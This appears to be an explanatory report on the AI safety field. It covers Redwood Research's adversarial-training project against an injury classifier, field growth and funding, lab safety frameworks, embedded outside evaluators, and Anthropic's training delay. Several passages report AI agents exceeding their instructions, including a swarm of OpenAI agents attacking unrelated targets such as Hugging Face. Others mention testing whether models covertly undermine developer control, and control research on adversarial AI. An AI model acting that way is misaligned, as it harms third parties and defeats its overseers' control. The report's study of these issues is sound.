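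The team thought this happened partly because it had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, which led them to write borderline cases. Other contractors who labelled the tool-assisted training examples judged only 62% of them injurious. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting those examples, so contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack and had not become much more reliable in general.

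A deeper problem was that the classifier often failed because it did not understand the story, whereas a powerful system that deliberately harmed people would understand what it was doing. In one early example, priests cast deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the next sentences were "A few did. And they were successful." Smaller language models continued the story as if Fil were unharmed.

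Christiano had pointed out this difference while the project was under way. He thought it made the work perhaps half as useful, rather than a hundred times less useful, but acknowledged that he might be biased because he had proposed the project. By 2022 Redwood considered the difference more important. It wanted future tests in which a model could cause the forbidden outcome only through skill, because otherwise a better model would improve the results without teaching researchers much about alignment.

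One reader gave the exploding eyes passage to GPT-3, which found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since Thomas had designed the passage to fool a different model, and that a fair test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took to fail. Redwood was right about how to measure robustness, but the example also shows how much of the original failure came from using a small model. Redwood's classifier had 304 million parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 500 times as many.

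The project also had little influence. Anthropic later built constitutional classifiers, filters meant to stop people from tricking its chatbots into giving dangerous answers. Redwood had worked on a similar problem before ChatGPT existed, and had also paid people to search for failures. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez of Anthropic whether Redwood's earlier paper had helped, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt report that it made little or no difference. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should have assumed its first paper would go badly and begun with a project that took a month.

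He also regrets the overconfident announcement. Redwood felt pressure to look strong because it was competing with Anthropic to hire people and wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work. Although Redwood was a nonprofit, competing for recruits gave it some of the same incentives as a company. Several people complained about the announcement, and he found Karnofsky's criticism the most helpful.

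### A training course and a shared office

In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for a three-week course, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Shlegeris modelled it on a programming course he had taken at 19, where everyone worked intensely and could quickly get help when stuck. He wanted to give people interested in alignment the same kind of start in machine learning.

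He says about 70% of the purpose was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better, and the rest was to persuade others to join the field. One participant, a successful trader at a financial firm, said at the time that he was very unlikely to give up his salary, but he now works on safety at an AI company.

Shlegeris believes that many of the participants, perhaps most, went on to work on AI safety, though he accepts that a lot of them would have done so anyway. The evidence that people found the teaching useful is stronger. One participant who later ran ARC's model testing called it the best course she had taken by a wide margin. By spring 2023 her group had hired three people through Redwood's courses and recruitment, and was trying out two more.

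Redwood also ran Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. ARC's testing group worked there before it had its own office. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff worked there too, and Open Philanthropy paid for its use of the space. Constellation gave small organisations some of what a lab or university offers, including colleagues and practical help. But researchers there also shared the office with the people who decided on their grants. Several people said they felt pressure to agree with the funders and senior researchers there, even over lunch. The head of ARC's testing group said she had never felt she had to defer to anyone.

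### The critique of 2023

In 2023 a group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood under a pseudonym. They calculated that it had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The first $10 million grant came in 2021, when Redwood had almost no track record beyond its founders' reputations. FTX's charitable fund had promised another $6.6 million, which Redwood never received.

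About a third of the $21 million was for Constellation, which left about $14 million for Redwood's own work over roughly two years. The critics thought Redwood could have produced research at least as good for $4 million to $8 million. They preferred its best interpretability paper to most of its other work, but considered that paper no more impressive than one written mainly by two independent researchers and another by two PhD students.

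They also compared Redwood with CHAI, which they estimated had about $3 million a year. Without Constellation, Redwood had about

$7 million / $3 million ≈ 2.3

times as much. The critics accepted that the two had similar numbers of people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Part of the gap was due to pay. A fairly junior engineer at Redwood earned $150,000 to $250,000, against $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the area, though a company might have paid up to $500,000. If a nonprofit wants to compete with companies for engineers, it will look expensive beside a university.

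The critics' main complaint about the research was that Redwood had few experienced machine learning researchers, the most experienced of whom had spent four years at OpenAI. The critics thought specialists could have warned Redwood about the injury project, since hundreds or thousands of researchers had tried for almost a decade to make models robust, with little success. They also said that Redwood published too little and wrote mostly for people already concerned about AI risk, which gave outside specialists few chances to correct it.

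Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor who had once advised Open Philanthropy, disagreed that the failure showed Redwood had picked the wrong problem. He argued that almost any ambitious project looks hopeless in hindsight if it fails, and said people had advised him against several of his own most successful ones. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem but executed the project badly, and should have realised much sooner that its methods were unlikely to work.

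Steinhardt had advised Redwood on the follow-up experiments, so he was not neutral, but he knew the work well and his account was not especially flattering. He said the team had spent several months on these experiments when one or two should have been enough, and had lost a few weeks to a difficulty already familiar in the research literature. This supports the critics' belief that more expertise would have saved time, but it is not a reason to avoid problems that most specialists consider too hard. Avoiding them would leave a nonprofit with little reason to exist. The critics replied that they had not meant to object to the choice of problem.

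Others doubted that the advice was practical. Few senior machine learning researchers cared about alignment, and the labs also wanted to hire those who did. Redwood had talked seriously with Perez and Rohin Shah about joining, but Perez chose Anthropic and Shah stayed at DeepMind. Shlegeris thinks either would have helped a lot.

The critics were also concerned about Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy, its main funder. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy while he sat on Redwood's board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and the two organisations had further personal connections. The critics suspected that these ties had made Open Philanthropy less careful with its money. They could not show this, but much of Redwood's research was unpublished, so outsiders had no good way to check Open Philanthropy's judgment.

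One defender of Redwood doubted that its money would otherwise have gone to other safety groups, since Open Philanthropy then had more money than good ways to spend it. Steinhardt thought Open Philanthropy was biased against academics and had passed over some who were obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker admitted being slow to contact people Steinhardt had suggested, partly because of work helping organisations that had lost funding when FTX collapsed. Staff time and connections therefore affected who received money, even when the funder had plenty of it.

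The critics also objected to how Redwood treated its staff, reporting burnout, job trials that lasted up to four months and dismissals with little warning. They relied on confidential interviews, so readers could not check most of the details. Redwood disputed the claim that its leaders did not prioritize work culture. But Thomas shared many of the critics' concerns. He agreed that Redwood produced too little research and largely blamed its structure and management.

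Some of these problems came from growing too quickly. According to Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months. It managed this once, and by mid-2022 had about 20 people, including many interns. Then it changed its research direction, and people left, some by choice and some because Redwood no longer wanted them. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff, and for a while only Shlegeris and Greenblatt were left.

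Redwood has since grown again, to 12 full-time employees by mid-2025, and now mostly studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. Shlegeris's main regret about the early years is that Redwood hired so many people before it knew what it was good at.

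## How large the shift was: people, papers and money

In October 2021, when it was hiring researchers, Redwood Research guessed that about 100 people were working on alignment because they worried about existential risk. By its estimate, 30 were at organisations devoted to alignment, 30 at industry labs and 30 at universities, and 10 worked independently.

The thirds are equal partly because of rounding. Redwood rounded the total to the nearest power of ten and the other figures to the nearest half power, which allows only values like 10, 30 and 100, so a "30" could mean anything from about 18 to 56 people. The estimate suggests that labs and universities each had a couple of dozen alignment researchers or more, but it can't show which had the most.

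### Movement and growth

At the end of 2016, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain together had roughly half a dozen technical safety researchers, according to Sebastian Farquhar's estimates in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). MIRI had the largest group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each.

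The whole field was small too. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) collects several earlier estimates, including Benjamin Todd's that the number of technical researchers grew from about 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2022. If that is right, the field roughly tripled while the number at the labs grew about fivefold, and the labs' share rose from around 20% to around 30%. These figures come from different people using different definitions, so the change in share could easily be larger or smaller.

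Job changes by existing researchers can explain only a small part of this. MIRI had six research staff at the end of 2015, and FHI had a few more people on technical work. If all of them had left for a lab or a university, they would have filled perhaps ten of the roughly 60 positions there in 2021. Even if Redwood's two figures were 18 each, they would have filled fewer than a third of those positions. Most of them did not leave, and MIRI's research team grew to about 20 by early 2020.

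Researchers moving between organizations mattered more at the beginning. Farquhar reports that several key researchers went from MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, and a few such recruits could make up most of a team of three or four. By 2021 the labs had also hired people who had never worked at the older nonprofits. So the shift was mostly growth in new places, and the older groups became a smaller share of the field without shrinking much.

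Some researchers changed subject without changing employer, which makes the university figures hard to interpret. Percy Liang, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan planned to give their Open Philanthropy projects a combined 0.6 of a full-time researcher's time, so most of the growth from grants like these depended on the professors' students.

Redwood thought another 30 to 100 people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed. If so, the field may have been held back partly by a lack of suitable jobs, and a new team could have grown without taking staff from an old one.

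### Papers

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, by Riedel and Deibel, lists about 360 papers, books and reports on the safety of transformative AI that safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020. It excludes work that researchers would probably have done even if they had not been concerned about the safety of transformative AI. This rule should exclude most ordinary machine learning relabelled as safety research, but Riedel and Deibel had to guess at researchers' motives to apply it.

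The largest contributors of technical papers were two university groups, CHAI and FHI, and two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI was not among them because it no longer published most of its work. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries were papers it had first released years before. A count of papers therefore makes the shift away from MIRI look larger than it was, and it also leaves out any work the labs did not publish.

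Many papers had authors or funding from more than one organisation. Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally, so a paper by staff of DeepMind, FHI and MIRI counted as a third of a paper for each. This avoids counting it three times, but one of the three may have done nearly all the work.

| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| From organisations with a safety focus | 73 | 50 |
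| From everyone else | 19 | 32 |
| Total | 92 | 82 |

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in 2020. The pandemic may have contributed, and some organisations had probably not yet reported their newest papers when the database came out that December. Blog posts and other web pages in the database rose from 125 to 161. The rise in papers from everyone else would be expected if the subject was spreading to ordinary machine learning groups, but it only suggests this, because Riedel and Deibel had not tried to cover those groups fully.

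*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used a looser definition and found much faster growth. It counted preprints together with posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, and the total rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of this increase came from the forum, which only opened in 2018. The list of preprints was based on a collection from 2020, so it included fewer from after 2019. When the researchers trained a program to find newer ones, they found that the number of preprints was growing about as fast as the number of posts.

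They also sorted the articles into five topics by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Four Berkeley professors, Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Dragan and Stuart Russell, wrote the most about reinforcement learning agents. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote the most about the theoretical foundations of alignment. Foundations was still the largest topic, with 988 of about 3,200 articles, so the older kind of research continued while experimental work grew alongside it.

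Article counts overstate theory's share of the work, however, because theorists mostly wrote for the forum, where posts are often short and have one author. Armstrong had 154 articles on foundations alone. Experimenters mostly wrote preprints, a few of which had more than 60 authors. The count for the professors also depends on the definition used. Levine had 55 articles on agents, many of which Riedel and Deibel's stricter rule would probably have excluded.

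More papers do not necessarily mean more progress. The forum author Larks, who reviewed the field's research every year to advise donors, hoped that solving interesting problems would attract more people, who would solve more problems. Flint objected to this in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, comparing the field to a computer program that becomes harder to work on as it gets longer. He feared that most kinds of growth would make deep work more difficult, because people struggle to ignore the noise around them. One reader replied that a researcher at MIRI hardly read other people's work anyway, and thought the pressure to publish constantly did more harm in universities.

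Larks judged research by reading it, which is slower than counting papers but more informative. According to Flint, Larks found that much of the best work in 2020 came from large, well-funded organisations that did not need more donations.

### Money

Farquhar estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and FHI. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years, to $3.3 million and then $6.6 million, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. These totals include spending on strategy and outreach as well as technical research.

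Open Philanthropy's larger grants for technical safety from 2016 to 2021 totaled about $91.5 million, based on the amounts that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published.

| Recipient | Amount | Share with OpenAI | Share without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | $29.7 million | 32% | 48% |
| Independent nonprofits | $24.8 million | 27% | 40% |
| Students and individual researchers | $7.0 million | 8% | 11% |
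| OpenAI | $30.0 million | 33% | – |
| Total | $91.5 million | $91.5 million | $61.5 million |

The nonprofits are MIRI and Redwood. The university figure includes the grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for its work with CHAI. The table omits grants for policy work, support for FHI and some smaller or undated grants, so the shares are approximate.

OpenAI's share is the hardest to interpret because the grant was not restricted to safety research. Counting all of it as safety funding makes the labs look like a main recipient of charitable money for this work. Without it, none of the money in the table went to labs, and nearly half went to university groups.

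The size of the universities' lead over the nonprofits depends on two large grants from 2021, $12 million to renew CHAI's funding and about $10 million for Redwood's first grant. Both paid mostly for later work. Without them, the universities received $17.8 million and MIRI, the only nonprofit left in the count, received $14.8 million. That difference is surprisingly small, given that the funder had doubted MIRI's research in 2016.

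A list of grants also leaves out what companies spent on their own teams. Farquhar assumed that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing power. For Redwood's 30 lab researchers, that gives

30 × $300,000 = $9 million

a year. Open Philanthropy's grants in the table, without OpenAI, averaged about $10 million a year. By 2021, then, the companies were probably spending about as much on safety research as its largest charitable funder, and possibly more, since pay had gone up and experiments on large models were expensive. Anthropic's first funding round, at $124 million, was bigger than the whole table, but much of that money was for building models.

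Spending can rise without anyone new joining the field. Farquhar pointed out that a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost roughly ten times as much afterwards. If the cost of employing ten people rose from $30,000 to $300,000 each per year, the field's annual spending would rise by $2.7 million. He thought such moves had probably increased spending in 2016 by more than they increased output, but acknowledged that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind.

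### Did the 2021 distribution last?

McAleese counted the equivalent of 277 full-time technical researchers in 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the number at 604 in September 2025. Sorting both lists by type of institution allows a comparison with Redwood's estimate.

| | Redwood Research, 2021 | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 30 | 55 | 90 |
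| Universities | 30 | 68 | 136 |
| Nonprofits and small companies | 30 | 74 | 327 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Independent and others | 10 | 80 | not counted |
| Total | 100 | 277 | 604 |

The jump between 2021 and 2022 comes mostly from different counting methods. McAleese searched for people one organisation at a time and included independent researchers, trainees and some students, whereas Redwood made a quick guess. Among people with a listed organisation, the share at large AI companies fell from 28% in 2022 to 15% in 2025, and the share at universities fell from 35% to 23%. The share at nonprofits and small companies rose from 38% to 54%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, was the largest employer on the list, with 50 technical staff.

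Most of this growth was at new organisations. About 78% of the people counted in 2025 worked at organisations founded in 2021 or later, including 40 at Anthropic and 31 at METR.

The fall in the labs' share may not be real, because lab staff are the hardest to count. Nonprofits often list their researchers on their websites, but large companies seldom say who works on safety. In 2022 McAleese relied partly on the names on safety papers, and his estimate for DeepMind ranged from 5 to 60 people. His 2025 list counts only 15 people at OpenAI, fewer than in 2022, and 30 at DeepMind, the bottom of the range that a member of its team had given. If his other figures are right, the large companies would need about 220 safety researchers, almost two and a half times his count, to make up 30% of the field. That is possible, given how fast the labs have grown.

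McAleese probably undercounted universities as well. A researcher at CHAI told him that the group had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that his list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. He agreed that he had really counted people at AI safety organisations.

Charitable money still goes mainly to universities and nonprofits. Open Philanthropy listed 25 grants from around early 2025, many of them for policy work. The grants totaled $27.9 million, of which universities received about $11.4 million and frontier labs received nothing.

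## Whether safety staff changed what the labs did

Many of the people who joined the labs to work on safety wanted to do research and also to influence which models the companies built, how carefully they tested them and when they waited. To judge whether safety staff had this influence, outsiders can compare several specific promises the companies made after 2021 with what happened. Counts of staff and papers don't measure it.

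### Superalignment and the OpenAI board

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. If OpenAI's total computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. Still, few labs had promised their safety staff anything so specific.

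Four months later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Sutskever voted to dismiss him, along with three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They gave the staff almost no explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed it too. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and only D'Angelo kept his seat on the new board.

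OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the mission ahead of profit, so sceptics took its defeat as proof that formal control of a lab gives little real power. Defenders of the structure point to a law firm's review, which concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of product safety or the pace of development. They argue that the crisis therefore did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. But directors who tried to stop one would need the support of the same employees, who would again have a lot of money to lose.

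The Superalignment team published some research, including experiments on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

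This is the clearest case of a lab failing its safety staff, who included a co-founder of the company. In OpenAI's defense, it is probably true that the company moved the remaining researchers to other teams and that Sutskever's part in the board crisis would have weakened his team whatever OpenAI thought of its work. But the promise of computing power was a weak safeguard if it depended on Sutskever's relationship with the chief executive.

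### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first lab safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within eight months. In such a framework, a company lists dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It then commits to testing for them and to having certain safeguards in place before it goes further.

These rules have affected at least one product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. But Anthropic had also promised in its first framework to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause alone because it no longer thought this would help while its rivals continued. OpenAI had already said it might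 relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The nonprofit METR has checked some of Anthropic's reasoning about AI systems that do AI research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from such systems. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR assessed the August report more favorably in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

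The public also got a more reassuring version of the August report than METR did. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, more generally criticizes schemes that require a company to argue convincingly that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows how to do this for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the judgments will be unprincipled and controversial, and that companies will be under great pressure to continue. Westover expects them to carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

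Defenders of written thresholds say they give outsiders something to check. Anthropic had to set a threshold before METR could say that the company's models might have crossed it. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks, a practice that began voluntarily.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised that Anthropic would give an outside team roughly the same access as its employees. He wanted more caution partly because of an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

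Anthropic began by giving employee-level access to six people from METR. They have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

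METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Its staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

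However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public from this assessment, so the assessment doesn't show how well the narrower terms announced in October will work.

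Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might covertly undermine their developers' control. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

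Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that access limited to agreed topics fell short of Altman's promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the deal. Apollo soon used that right, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported its statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might prevent a definite finding.

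Both companies gave outsiders access though no law required it, and METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Public relations alone doesn't explain this very well, but the timing doesn't show that safety staff were responsible either. Сизов reports that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August, and that these had increased demand for independent checks. Safety staff may have prepared the plans long before, and their employers may have adopted them because of the incidents.

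### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible laws for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic had taken by itself. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers that define it, harder to steal. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

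That July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had now slowed down alone, at least briefly. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

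Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They suspected that this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

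Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic kept this up, Lifland expected it to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during the wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

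Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Lifland's group called the essay a step in the right direction, but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. Their estimate measures only lost time. If Anthropic does use the six weeks to protect its weights and correct faults in its training, the delay could reduce the risk by more than two or three days would suggest.

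Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought someone at Anthropic would expose such a blatant deception. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to police itself when the company proposing to slow down was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay.

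### Did safety researchers bring dangerous AI closer?

Some critics think the move into the labs did more harm than any of these measures could undo. They point first to GPT-3. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release, so it would have time to make them safe. He wanted to use all 10,000 processors in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when a few dozen was a lot for one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

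Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers for similar projects. The scaling laws paper, which four of Anthropic's seven founders had helped write, helped these rivals, as did OpenAI's published work on human feedback.

Critics also argue that if the danger came from companies racing to build powerful AI, Anthropic made the race worse by becoming another well-funded competitor. The safety community recommended jobs at the labs to talented engineers and praised some of the companies as responsible. Critics say this gave the labs staff they would otherwise have had trouble finding and discouraged people from opposing them. In their view, the labs got more capable models and a better reputation, and everyone else had less time to work out how to control the technology.

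One reply is that somebody else would have scaled up language models anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network GPT-3 used, and the potential rewards were enormous. Hao found evidence against this. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, proposed combining the company's computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the proposal until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague project. OpenAI's work therefore very likely affected the timing, but this evidence does not show how much later others would have scaled up or whether they would have taken more care.

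Another reply is that researchers need capable models to test safety methods on. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, and says researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models. This is a good reason to use the present models well, but it is harder to reconcile with the argument for founding Anthropic in 2021, which was that the large models of the time already raised safety problems worth studying. If those models were too weak to teach researchers much, the main benefit of building them was to reach the later ones sooner.

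Amodei's main defence is that a careful company can set norms for the others, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is his own account, and he doesn't name the companies or practices.

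Anthropic held back at least once when it might have released a chatbot first. It had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but kept it private until the following March, partly for fear of starting a race. Defenders of Anthropic can cite this as restraint at a commercial cost, but it also shows that one company's restraint achieves little when another is ready to go ahead.

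The argument between the two sides depends partly on numbers that nobody has. One of StanislavKrym's readers supposed that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic developed powerful AI quickly, and 60% of the time if anyone else did. Suppose too that founding Anthropic gave it a chance *q* of getting there first, but that the extra competition lowered everyone's chance of a good outcome by *d*. The chance of a good outcome is then

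0.8*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) − *d* = 0.6 + 0.2*q* − *d*.

So founding the company helped only if *d* is less than 0.2*q*. If *q* is 25%, the benefit disappears once the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by five percentage points. People can accept more acceleration the safer they think Anthropic is relative to its rivals, and almost none if they see little difference between the labs.

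### Pay, secrecy and dependence on the employer

Researchers who join a company can lose some of their freedom to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised after the report, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

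OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms, but they may still have affected the public record. Until it dropped them, silence from former safety staff was poor evidence that they had no complaints. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them.

Shares can influence people even without a clause attached. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic's own safety researchers don't meet this standard, and neither do those at other labs that pay staff partly in shares. A researcher whose savings depend on the share price has a reason to hope that the next model is safe enough to sell, though that doesn't make the research wrong.

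Lab researchers also need their employer's permission to use unreleased models and to publish their findings. A researcher who resigns in protest loses access to those models, whereas a professor who criticises a company can keep working on the same subject. Leike could continue similar work because another frontier lab hired him. Outside evaluators have more freedom than employees, but they also depend on the company for access, and it can end a pilot or decline to renew it.

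Many employees speak publicly. John Schulman and Sutskever, who had both left OpenAI, were among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support new tools for controlling the pace of AI, but did not ask the signatories' own employers to stop anything.

### Separating influence from coincidence

A lab with a large safety team may behave carefully because of the team, or it may have hired the team because its leaders were already careful. It may also be responding to customers, bad publicity or the prospect of regulation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the lab had planned before its safety staff objected.

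For Anthropic's delay, the useful records would be the training schedule from before the decision, the messages in which someone asked for more time, and logs of what the computers did instead. OpenAI could settle most of the argument about Superalignment by publishing how much computing power the team requested and received each month. A list of the launches that safety staff tried to postpone, with the outcome of each attempt, would be even more informative because it would include the attempts that failed.

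Without such records, the best public evidence comes from decisions that disadvantaged the lab and followed a rule written beforehand. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are a fairly good example, since Anthropic had described what would trigger them before the model existed. The embedded evaluators are weaker evidence, because both companies acted after embarrassing incidents. Comparing similar labs with different safety teams would help, but there are only a few frontier labs, and they differ in many other ways.

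Most of what outsiders know about internal disputes comes from resignations, leaks and interviews. These sources over-represent conflicts that safety staff lost, because people who quietly persuade a manager to run another test rarely resign or talk to journalists. Company announcements have the opposite bias. METR has seen internal records at Anthropic that could help correct both biases, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.
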